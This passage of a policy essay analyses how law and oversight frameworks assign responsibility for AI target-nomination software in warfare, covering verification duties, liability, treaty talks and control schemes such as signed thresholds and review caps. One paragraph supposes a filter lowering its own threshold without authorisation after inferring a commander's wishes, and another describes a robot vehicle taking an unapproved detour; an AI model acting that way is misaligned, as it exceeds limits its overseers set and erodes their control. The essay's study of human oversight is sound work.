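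Article 36 could reply that the gun usually follows simple rules, while the software has learned its criteria from examples. That is a fair reason to treat opaque filters more strictly. It does not explain why the halt should cover the warship detector before anyone has examined it, even though a learned tank profile would be examined first under the group's treaty proposal.

A halt would also return armies to their earlier methods. Human analysts would again have to choose which feeds to watch, and most of the drone video would go unseen. At Minab, a halt might have saved the school if Maven scored the site as a target, but staff without AI could have made the same mistake using the old database entry.

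The statement's claim about the pattern so far is hard to assess because it cites no figures or cases. The article in *JUSTICE* describes a different practice, in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers meet in a "Target Room" to revise the suggested targets, and only a commander can decide to attack. The officers who spoke about Lavender described something much closer to what Article 36 describes. Airwars' figures from Somalia show more strikes after Maven came into use, but the rules were also looser then, which could explain the increase.

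### "Sole basis" and "primary basis"

The ICRC says that a system's output must not be the sole basis for a legal assessment. Article 36 says that AI must not be the primary basis for a decision about life and death. The difference between "sole" and "primary" would decide many cases, because a person can rely mainly on a system's output without relying on it alone.

Suppose an operator gets the lorry with its score of 0.71, opens a second satellite picture that is too blurred to show the load, and approves. An army could say that it had followed the ICRC's advice because the operator looked at more than the score, though the ICRC would want a much more thorough check. The score was still the primary basis for the approval. One test is to ask whether the operator would have approved the lorry on the second picture alone.

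The ICRC would have little objection to the earlier team, which investigates four leads a day and spends a full working day on each, provided the designers had done their part. Article 36's halt would stop the team for now, because its leads come from a filter. Article 36's permanent rule might let the team resume, since by the end of the day the patrol's report and the new drone pass matter far more than the score. The two organisations therefore disagree more about what armies should do today than about the rules they eventually want.

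They also differ over software that recognises protected people and places. The ICRC encourages armed forces to develop tools that detect civilians or protective emblems and warn of their presence. Moyes is wary of weapons that use similar software to hold fire. The law presumes that people are civilians, and a machine that spares only the ambulances it recognises shifts the burden onto civilians to make themselves recognisable. Commanders may also attack in more places because they trust the machine to hold fire.

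An army could accept both points by treating a warning as a reason to stop, but never taking the lack of one as a reason to go ahead. This rule would be hard to follow consistently when using a filter, because an operator who has seen the emblem warning work a hundred times starts to see a screen without a warning as evidence that no ambulance is there.

Article 36 asks for more disclosure than the ICRC does. The ICRC wants armies to record the limits of their tests, make them available to users, and review their own operations, but it does not recommend in its annex that they publish any of this. Outsiders would know as little about an army's thresholds as they know about Maven's, whether the army followed all sixteen recommendations or ignored them.

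## What the law requires, and of whom

The main legal rule on checking targets is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but this duty to verify is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

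### Who plans or decides upon an attack

When diplomats negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now apply them to more people. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites Britain's military manual, which gives responsibility to anyone with any discretion in how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief and their planners to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

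The operator who approved the lorry had that discretion. So, presumably, did the commander, who decided in advance that approved launchers in the district would go straight to a drone crew. It is harder to say whether the engineer who had lowered the threshold to 0.65 six months earlier had it, because the choice affected every later attack in which the army used the filter, but there was no attack yet to plan or decide upon. The duty also concerns particular people and objects. Sari's example applies to the farm track too: a person can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or a lorry.

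The six months matter less than whether the threshold was set for a particular operation. A staff officer who sets a threshold for next week's offensive because the target list is too short is probably planning an attack, while a company engineer who sets the same threshold as the default for every customer is not. The Israeli intelligence staff who reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets look much more like planners than like the engineer. No court seems to have ruled on this question.

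An engineer's work can still affect whether other people meet the duty. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations. A filter is part of such a system. A commander who adopts one without asking how often it flags farm lorries has arguably not done everything feasible, even if every operator works carefully.

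### Verification in four parts

Sari describes target selection as the gradual narrowing of a pool of possible targets over the whole targeting cycle, from the political leaders' choice of target sets to the attacking unit's last check that it has found the right object. A filter adds a machine to this process, so its designers share in the selection, as do the people who set the criteria at the other stages.

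Verification also happens in stages, and Sari divides it into four elements. Information gathering means collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings. Reliability assessment means judging how far to trust that evidence. Legal characterization means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the law allows the army to attack. Individuation means confirming that the object the army is about to hit is the one that the evidence and legal decision concern.

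Sari discusses autonomous weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on the source of any match. People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but only the machine identifies and attacks the particular radar. A weapon with a learned model raises a further problem because it looks for proxies for the legally relevant features, and its reliability depends on how well those proxies match them.

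That problem also applies to filters, since a prepaid phone card is a poor indicator that someone is a fighter. The division into four elements applies too, but the timing differs. Nobody can verify the Harpy's target before launch, because nobody knows which radar it will be. A filter puts a particular lorry on the operator's screen before anyone attacks, so people can complete all four elements in time.

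For the lorry that scored 0.71, the work divides roughly like this:

| Element | What it involves here | Who performs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Video of the lorry and its surroundings | The drone's crew and the staff who direct it; the operator, by requesting more |
| Reliability assessment | How old and clear the video is, and how often the filter is wrong about such vehicles | Engineers and testers beforehand; the operator for this video |
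| Legal characterization | Whether launchers are military objectives, and whether anything forbids attacking this vehicle | Staff and lawyers who approved the class; then the operator or commander, with legal advice |
| Individuation | Whether this vehicle is a launcher, and whether the crew is aiming at the vehicle in the file | The filter, provisionally; then the operator and the drone crew |

The operator wrongly decided that the vehicle was a launcher. The drone crew could then correctly identify the lorry in the file and hit it. A final check that the vehicle matches the file protects people from a crew that aims at the wrong vehicle, but not from a mistake in the file.

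Designers contribute to all four elements in a general way, but they cannot complete them for a particular lorry they have never seen. Similarly, Sari notes that under Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not discharge the duty, and staff have to keep reassessing the target until the attack. A place on a filter's list, which no person has approved yet, can hardly discharge it either. So if the relocation argument correctly describes a targeting cell, and nobody there really examines the nominated vehicles, the army is probably breaking the law, unless the law allows the software itself to complete the verification.

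The duty to verify covers only what an army is going to attack, so it does not help with a launcher that the filter leaves out, but Article 57(3) might. It requires an army that can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to attack the one expected to endanger civilians least. In the earlier example, an operator who knew about both the listed launcher beside houses and the unlisted one in an empty field would have had to choose the one in the field. An army could reply that it had no choice to make, since nobody knew about the second launcher. But its own filter had recorded and scored that launcher, and showing the operator candidates just below the threshold would have taken little effort.

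### How sure an attacker must be

States disagree about how much certainty the duty requires. Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under its manual, being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. Sari thinks no fixed level can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

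Norway's standard is the easiest to apply to the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, where setting A had the higher threshold and setting B the lower.

| Share of vehicles that are military | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among all nominations | 29% | 13% |
| Among approvals, if the operator rejects 70% of civilian vehicles | 57% | 33% |
| Among approvals, if the operator rejects 90% of civilian vehicles | 80% | 60% |

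Under either setting, a nomination alone falls far short of "more likely than not". The score of 0.71 does not change that, because it is a 71 percent probability only if engineers have adjusted the scores to match real frequencies in that district.

The middle row matters most for the dispute over who decides. With the same skill, an operator who rejects 70 percent of the civilian vehicles is right more often than not under A but wrong two times out of three under B. Whoever moved the threshold has made it much harder for the operator to meet the legal standard, possibly without either of them noticing. Averages don't settle any single case, since the operator may have excellent evidence about a particular lorry, but an operator with only a blurred picture has little else to go on.

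The duty is to do everything feasible, so an army that has done so may still attack a civilian without breaching it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones such as danger to the army's own troops and a shortage of drones. Sari also counts the risk that an opportunity will disappear while somebody checks. But Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for not taking precautions. On that view, an army could not justify inadequate checks by citing a quota of a thousand decisions an hour.

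### Whether a machine may make the legal assessment

If, as the ICRC holds, people cannot delegate the legal assessment of an attack to a machine, then whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make. The ICRC's proposed limits on time and area are meant to make that assessment realistic.

Sari thinks this cannot work. Verification requires classifying the particular object under attack, and there is no such object yet when a person activates the weapon. Anyone who reserves the whole legal assessment for people must therefore conclude that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. A few scholars accept that, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would instead drop the ban on delegation. In Sari's view, Article 57 assigns the duty to those who plan or decide on an attack but lets them use machines to fulfil that duty. Even a weapon can apply the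 rule that people count as civilians in cases of doubt, by holding fire when its confidence is below a set level.

Sari argues that the duty to verify targets requires people to take part, other things being equal, where they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. A machine may do everything only if it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

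Much of the argument assumes that verification needs a particular object. Sari supports this assumption with the treaty's wording and with judgments of war crimes tribunals, one of which refused to accept that the kind of zone where attacks took place made them lawful. The ICRC could still answer that a person who sends a weapon over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes knows enough about whatever it might hit.

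Filters avoid this dilemma because the operator sees the lorry before the attack, so the ICRC can insist on a human assessment of every target without making filters unlawful. But Sari asks anyone who wants to keep legal assessments human to specify which element of verification they mean. That question is useful for filters too, because an army could otherwise report that a person made every legal determination even if software had gathered the information, judged its reliability and matched the vehicle to the class, and the person had only pressed "approve".

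### When developers or commanders commit a crime

Failing to verify a target breaches the law of war, but it isn't a war crime in itself. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors usually have to prove intent and knowledge. Someone who directs an attack at civilians is guilty if the attack was intentional and they knew the targets were civilians. The operator who honestly took irrigation pipes for launch rails did not commit that crime, however careless the mistake. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for guilt under the wording of Additional Protocol I, and that standard could cover an operator who approved the lorry without looking.

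Engineers are further removed from a crime than operators are. In *Mind the Gap* (2014), the legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack ask whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. One difficulty is that a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict, and developers may finish their work before the conflict begins. This is probably less of an obstacle for filters than for the weapons people imagined in 2014, because engineers and military staff keep adjusting filters during a campaign.

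Even then, intent is difficult to establish. An engineer does not direct the attack, so a prosecutor would probably have to charge the engineer with helping somebody else commit a crime. The Rome Statute requires that an accomplice act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who lowers a threshold to find more launchers has no such purpose. One who builds a class called "suspected fighter" around an ethnic group's phone habits, knowing that the army means to kill civilians from that group, would face a serious risk of conviction. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the engineer to have assisted.

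In her chapter *Are Programmers In or Out of Control?*, Marta Bo is more willing to trace responsibility back to programmers. She argues that their control begins during development and extends to how the system behaves in use, so they may be responsible for risks they could have understood and foreseen. On that view, it matters a great deal whether anyone tested the filter on lorries carrying pipe. But the Rome Statute normally requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is more than foreseeing a risk.

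Large lists make this requirement hard to apply. If a sample check shows that one person in ten on a list has no link to an armed group, whoever approves the use of the whole list can be practically certain that some of those attacked will be civilians. But they don't know which ones, and they hope that each person is a fighter. The law has not settled whether this kind of certainty amounts to an intention to attack civilians. A prosecutor could make the case more easily against someone who saw the sample results, knew that no one would review the names properly, and went ahead.

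A commander can be guilty of ordering a crime, or of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The second requires only that the commander should have known about the crimes, which is a much easier standard to meet than the one for engineers. But someone must first have committed a crime, and repeated honest mistakes by hurried operators may not be crimes.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is proved guilty, and may owe compensation if they break the law of war. This covers the operator, the commander and the uniformed staff who configure the filter, so it should usually be unnecessary to decide which of them was most at fault. A company engineer may not be acting for the state, so the state may not be responsible for the engineer's error. It is still responsible for an attack in which its forces relied on untested software. If the forces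 did everything feasible, there may be no breach, and the farmer's family would then have no claim against anyone under this rule.

### Whether a filter needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly applies to autonomous weapons, but whether it applies to a filter depends on what counts as a weapon, means or method.

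Sari surveys national definitions and finds that nearly all of them define a weapon by its capacity to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Decision-support software does none of these things, but it might still be part of a weapon system. Definitions like Australia's cover what is necessary for a weapon to function as intended. A missile works just as well with coordinates from a human analyst, so a filter at headquarters would probably fall outside such definitions. France's looser description, interconnected equipment linked by "functional dependencies", might cover a program in which the same screen marks a vehicle, suggests a weapon and sends the order to attack.

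The words "means or method" in the treaty rule offer another basis for legal review. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and nominating thousands of people by their phone records for rapid approval could be one. In a 2022 chapter on the rule, Klonowska argued for reviewing decision-support systems. Reviewers who treated such targeting as a method would have to examine the procedure together with the software, including how long operators spend on each target, because the same filter could be lawful in one targeting cell and unlawful in another.

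The treaty rule doesn't specify whether a changed setting makes a weapon "new". A sensible test is whether the reviewers already considered the setting. If they examined a filter's results at every threshold from 0.60 to 0.90, staff can move from 0.80 to 0.65 without another review. If they saw results only for 0.80, nobody has determined whether the filter is lawful at 0.65, and the shares in the table above suggest the change could matter. If reviewers approved a range, staff in the field would also know how far they may go, and wouldn't have to decide in the middle of a campaign whether they are modifying a weapon.

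States not bound by Additional Protocol I may review weapons under their own rules, and the United States Army has a regulation for this. Turkey said at the UN talks in September 2026 that it would conduct such reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a UN transcript.

### The American rule on human judgment

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. American officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, with no single level of judgment that fits every weapon and situation.

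The programme office and its engineers have to design the weapon so that people can exercise judgment. This puts part of the responsibility on the people who hold the power, according to the relocation argument. But the directive covers weapon systems. It applies to software inside an armed drone that points out possible targets to the drone's operator, because that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It probably doesn't apply if the same model runs at headquarters and puts the same vehicles on a list, although the operator's decision may be identical.

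### The UN talks

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its June 2026 draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The draft calls for human judgment and control but does not require constant direct control. It also calls for human assessment of legal obligations under a responsible chain of command. Sari finds the last phrase ambiguous, because it could mean that a person must make the assessment or only that a person must answer for it.

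Filters fall outside the draft because they do not engage targets. The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target". The June draft keeps all three verbs, joined by "and", so a system must do all three. According to Sari, the August 2024 draft also included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which could have covered many filters, but the drafters removed that wording in November.

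Some delegations see a loophole in the three verbs. If "select" means giving final approval, a state could add a person who approves whatever the machine proposes and then deny that the weapon is autonomous. Sari proposes dropping "identify" and defining selection broadly enough to include identification and the other steps that narrow the targets. That would help with a weapon that has a token operator, but it would not cover a filter used at headquarters, because someone else still carries out the attack.

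The June draft also excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". In September the group's chair explained that this covers, for example, a particular formation those people have identified, but not a class of targets within which the machine chooses, according to the United Nations transcript. This helps clarify the rule for a weapon set to find "enemy tanks". For a filter connected to a weapon, it leaves open whether an operator who approves a lorry after 24 seconds has determined the target or only confirmed the machine's choice.

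The experts adopted their report by consensus at the end of that session, on 4 September according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended early on the 5th. Both dates can be right, since the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and called the final report "significantly watered down". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

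Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's members met in Geneva the following month. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. But the convention works by consensus, and in the last hours of the conference Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were removed from the text (Løvold, 2026). The experts now have a mandate to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

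That mandate is for autonomous weapons. States discussed decision support separately in June 2026, in informal UN exchanges on military AI. Human Rights Watch prepared its call for a moratorium for those exchanges. A delegation could try to bring filters into the Geneva talks by proposing to restore the deleted words about support, but any one state could block the change.

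## How control could be shared between designers, commanders and operators

An army could make its commanders answer for a filter's settings without a treaty. Its own rules could set who may change a threshold, who must be told about the change, and how many nominated targets one person may review in a day. Some theories of human control would support such rules, because under those theories control can be spread across several people and over time.

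### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires at least one person among the system's designers and users to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it. The "system" includes the operators and their screens as well as the software.

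Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts or people's reasons had been different. A filter tracks launchers if it lists a launcher but would have left the vehicle off if it had been a lorry carrying pipe. It tracks people's reasons if the list changes when those reasons change. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a filter need not do either perfectly.

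Suppose a contractor set the filter's threshold at 0.65 because the army pays a bonus for each launcher found. In spring the farmers go back to their fields, and the commander decides that sparing their lorries matters more than finding every launcher. If nobody in the army can move the threshold, the list stays the same, so the filter tracks the contractor's reasons rather than the commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking the operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a designer or a legislator. But they leave open whose reasons are relevant. Few people would count a bonus among the moral reasons for an attack, so this filter is probably not under meaningful human control.

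It may also fail tracing, which requires one person both to understand the system and to feel responsible for its effects. The contractor's engineer knows how the filter scores vehicles, but may not know that the army sends approved launchers straight to a drone crew, and may think of the job as supplying a tool. The operator and the commander know that people will blame them if a farmer dies, but neither knows how many farm lorries the filter flags at 0.65.

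A commander who could have asked for the test results was arguably "in a position to understand" the filter, so not having understood it would be no excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will allow the right manoeuvre in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check may be responsible for the crash, much as a drunk driver is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. But pilots also rely on engineers and inspectors, and if those people failed, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers also have a duty to make the check possible, so a contractor that kept its false-alarm figures secret would have failed in that duty.

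Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks tracking is too strict a requirement for control. A thermostat does not respond to a visitor's medical need for a warmer room. An owner who forgets to turn it up still controls it, but has used that control badly. Wood instead emphasizes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a machine then follows. For example, a commander who knows that an anti-tank weapon cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers can keep it away from building sites.

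Wood writes about autonomous weapons and the people who deploy them. The thermostat is a good comparison for a filter that the army can adjust. The contractor's filter is more like a thermostat that only the installer can adjust, and the installer has left. The people who know about the visitor can't change the policy that was set.

### Joining design to operations

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their conditions as requirements for engineers, while Ekelhof's account of targeting starts with the staff who choose and vet a target long before a pilot takes off. The two accounts complement each other, because the staff can use a filter only within the limits its designers built in, and the designers can make it respond to the staff's reasons only if they know those reasons. A contractor has to meet the staff to learn how many farm lorries they would accept among the flagged targets,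 and the staff have to see the test results to know what they are accepting.

On this combined view, the people who plan attacks would help design the filter, as soldiers partly did with Maven Smart System. The combination works best for targets that staff have studied in advance, such as the F-16 pilot's compound. When a filter finds a lorry that nobody was looking for, planners have decided much less beforehand, and more depends on the filter's design.

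Theories that cover only the operator leave out most of this. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds it striking that one detailed framework for autonomous weapons includes no human agents other than the operator, although many people influence such a weapon from further away.

### Command instead of control

Officers command people without supervising them minute by minute. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposed "command" as a way to keep someone responsible for machines that act too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, want the phrase to replace "meaningful human control" for all military AI, including weapons and decision support.

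Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do the job. They argue that constant supervision cancels a machine's speed advantage and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. But they define control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required. Much of the case for a new term therefore depends on this narrow definition of "control".

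In their invented example, a robot vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment, and asks to be told about any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives afterwards.

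Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, but it is less reassuring in a filter. If the target list was short and the radio was down, the filter might lower its own threshold because it inferred that the commander wanted more targets. A lieutenant would understand "find me launchers, but leave the farmers alone", whereas someone has to turn that sentence into a number for a filter. Framing the problem as one of command does not remove this step, though it does suggest that the commander should take part in it.

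### When everyone has a share

Hepworth and colleagues argue that "a chain of responsibility is always present", because people decide at every stage before a machine acts. The main objection to shared control is that such a chain can exist even if nobody in it made the decision that matters. The contractor chose 0.65, a programme officer accepted the product, the commander signed the standing order and the operator approved the lorry, but each can truthfully say that the attack depended on somebody else's decision.

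In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) admit that it can be impossible to hold one person responsible for an outcome that many produced, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. But they argue that armies, lawyers and ethicists have spent centuries developing ways to deal with this problem and now need to extend them to AI. Their argument also covers systems that don't fire weapons, such as a program that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile.

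That reply is mostly a promise, but their distinction between prior and real-time control makes it more definite. People who decide beforehand have more time to think but know less about the situation than people who decide on the spot. Van Diggelen and colleagues would therefore settle moral questions as early as possible and leave last-minute corrections to those on the spot. Many people would still share the work on a filter, but one person could answer for each decision: the engineer for the test figures, the commander for the threshold, and the operator for whether a particular lorry is a launcher.

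Sharing control fails if someone cannot do the part assigned to them. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has no time to understand the situation but takes the blame for the designer's mistake. An operator with 24 seconds for each vehicle is in much the same position.

### Four loops

*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes a method from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for setting out who should decide what. The method has four loops, one inside another. In the outermost loop, governance, legislators, lawyers and ethicists set laws and policies. In the design loop, developers decide what the system can do and which constraints users will be able to set. In the configuration loop, users set those constraints for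 a mission, and in the operation loop they carry out the mission.

Each loop governs the ones inside it, and people test the system in all four. If users find problems in operation, people in the other loops can go back and change the configuration, the design or even the policy. A new mission may require repeating some of the loops. Elands and colleagues say that the method still needs much research, and that no institution yet exists to judge whether the right people are taking part.

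The contractor set the threshold in the wrong loop. How many farm lorries to accept in this district this spring should be decided during configuration, but the contractor decided it during design, and the army had no way to change it.

### Signed thresholds and change logs

The simplest remedy is for a named commander to set the filter's threshold and sign for it. Testers would first show the commander how many launchers the filter misses and how many civilian vehicles it flags at each setting. The commander's approval would apply to one district for a fixed period.

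Control could be shared through an "advance control directive", which Devitt proposes for autonomous systems. It is modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. It would list the missions and conditions it covers, the commander's attitude to risk, and the functions for which the manufacturer and the commander are each responsible. The conditions matter because a score's reliability depends on them. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports with 95 percent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. A commander can rely on that in ordinary light, but not in fog or if the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A commander might therefore approve a threshold of 0.65 for clear weather only.

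Even good test results may not settle how many farm lorries to risk for one more launcher. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons often fail to show either that one option is better than another or that the two are equally good, as in a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The number of lorries to risk could be such a case. If so, the army has to commit itself to an answer, which is a good reason for an officer to choose the number rather than leave it at a contractor's default setting.

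A signature achieves little by itself. Kozlovski points out that naming somebody arbitrarily does not satisfy tracing, because the person needs the training and practical means to act on the responsibility. Devitt makes a similar point about consent: a patient's directive means little if the doctors left out important facts, and a commander who saw only favourable test results has not really chosen the threshold either.

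This arrangement would take up the commander's time, require some training in probability, and make changes slower. When tractors fill the roads in harvest week, staff would have to wait for the commander to sign again unless the commander had already approved a range.

Experience in medicine suggests that directives written in advance may not work. Devitt cites a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, although they have helped in some cases, such as with dementia patients. Illness changes quickly, and people cannot foresee enough of what will happen. Devitt hopes that directives for machines will work better, because people can limit what a machine does and it will not change its mind. A threshold is also much simpler than care at the end of life, since testers can count what happens at each setting, but war changes quickly, as illness does.

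Signatures are more useful when a log records who changed which setting, when and why. The log has to cover changes to the model as well as the threshold. If engineers retrain the model, a lorry that scored 0.60 last week may score 0.71 today, so a commander who signed for a threshold of 0.65 in effect has a different filter, even though nobody changed the threshold. Australia's rules for controlling weapons already call for an auditable record of decisions, according to Devitt.

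Storing a log takes little effort, but writing down reasons takes time, and staff under pressure may type "operational need" every time. Somebody also has to read the log, and the analyst's note about the Minab site never reached the main targeting database. If only investigators open the log, it will help assign blame after an attack. It could also help prevent one if the operator's screen showed a notice such as "threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.65 on Tuesday", with the name of the officer who lowered it.

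### Second sources and several options

Software could keep the "approve" button locked until the operator attached evidence from a second source, such as a patrol's report or a different kind of sensor. The second source has to be independent of the first, or one error can mislead everybody, as it did before the F/A-18 shootdown. A call to someone who had seen the lorry at the builder's yard might have helped, whereas having more people watch the same video probably would not have.

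This arrangement probably takes the most resources per target, because it requires drones, patrols and time. Commanders would be tempted to accept a blurred satellite picture as evidence. The school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues gives some support for making the extra effort, although its readers received the missing arguments, whereas an operator has to find the evidence.

Designers could also make the filter show more than one possibility. Instead of "launcher, 0.71", the screen might display "launcher or lorry with a long load", with a known example of each. For a commander choosing what to attack, it could show several targets along with the option of attacking none. Doctors have complained that their decision-support software lacks this. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to such software, includes in its title the words "the Artificial Intelligence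 only shows me one road".

Comparing options takes time, and ranking them can undo the benefit of comparing them, as it seems to have done for some of the students in Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment. Whoever writes the options also keeps a good deal of power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a philosophers' story in which a captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if Jim refuses. Jim has several options, but the responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. A filter's designers mean no such harm, but if their filter lists five farm lorries and leaves out the launcher under a net, the operator can't pick the launcher from that list.

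### Caps and realistic tests

A cap on how many nominations one person may review in a day would prevent the most rushed reviews. An army could base the cap on how long the slowest check that operators regularly need takes. If a proper review takes 80 minutes, as it did for the earlier team that compared 24 vehicles a day, one person can do six in an eight-hour shift.

Commanders may object that modern war leaves no time for such reviews, but figures from the war with Iran suggest that the lack of time is partly a decision about staffing. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At 80 minutes each, reviewing those would have taken 57 people a day. Reviewers also have to look at the candidates they reject. If only 29 percent of nominations were genuine, as in setting A of the earlier example, they would have had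 about 1,180 to review each day, which would have taken about 197 people. That is a lot for a targeting cell but not for the armed forces of the United States. The estimate leaves out the drones and analysts that the reviewers would call on, and staff had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war.

A cap also needs a rule for nominations that nobody gets to review. If they lapse, the army gives up some real targets, but letting them through unreviewed would be worse than having no cap.

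These arrangements are worth little unless they work at the pace and under the pressure of a real campaign. The army would have to test the filter with its own operators, on data from the district, with the usual quota and near the end of a long shift. Such tests can reveal problems that training has not fixed, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

Shoker and Dorsey want states to show that a system can operate within the law before deploying it, so the public does not have to find evidence of harm afterwards. They note that companies mostly test language models to compare them with competitors' models, and seldom study how people use the models under stress or lose their own skills over time. Such testing takes time and independent staff, and the Pentagon has been losing people who could help. Its centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

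### Where each arrangement belongs

In TNO's scheme, testing belongs in all four loops. Each of the other arrangements belongs mainly in one loop but depends on decisions made in others.

| Arrangement | Main loop | What it needs from other loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed threshold | Configuration | Policy on who may sign; a setting that the army can change; test results for each value |
| Log of changes | Design | A duty to read it; operators who see recent changes |
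| Second source | Operation | Policy that makes it compulsory; software that gives access to other sources |
| Several options | Design | Enough time in operation to compare them |
| Cap on nominations | Governance | Enough reviewers; a rule for the surplus |
| Testing under the conditions of use | All four | Authority to stop using a filter that fails |

In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, signing for setting A instead of B would cut the civilian vehicles on the list from about 299 to 100, and raise the number of military vehicles missed from 5 to 10. A log would change neither figure, but would record who changed the setting. The other arrangements affect what happens after nomination. Under B, an operator who rejects 70 percent of the civilian vehicles approves about 90. If a second source wrongly confirmed one in five of those, about 18 would remain. Showing several options might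 raise the rejection rate, and each gain of ten percentage points would spare about 30 civilian vehicles. A realistic test would show whether operators with 1.4 minutes per vehicle reject 70 percent of the civilian vehicles or only 50 percent, in which case they approve 149. A cap of 140 nominations would again give the operator 3.4 minutes for each, but 204 would go unreviewed. If the operator took them in random order, only about 18 of the 45 military vehicles on the list would get a review. If the operator started with the highest scores, the 140 would be the same vehicles that setting A nominates, so the cap would have the effect of a higher threshold that nobody had signed for.
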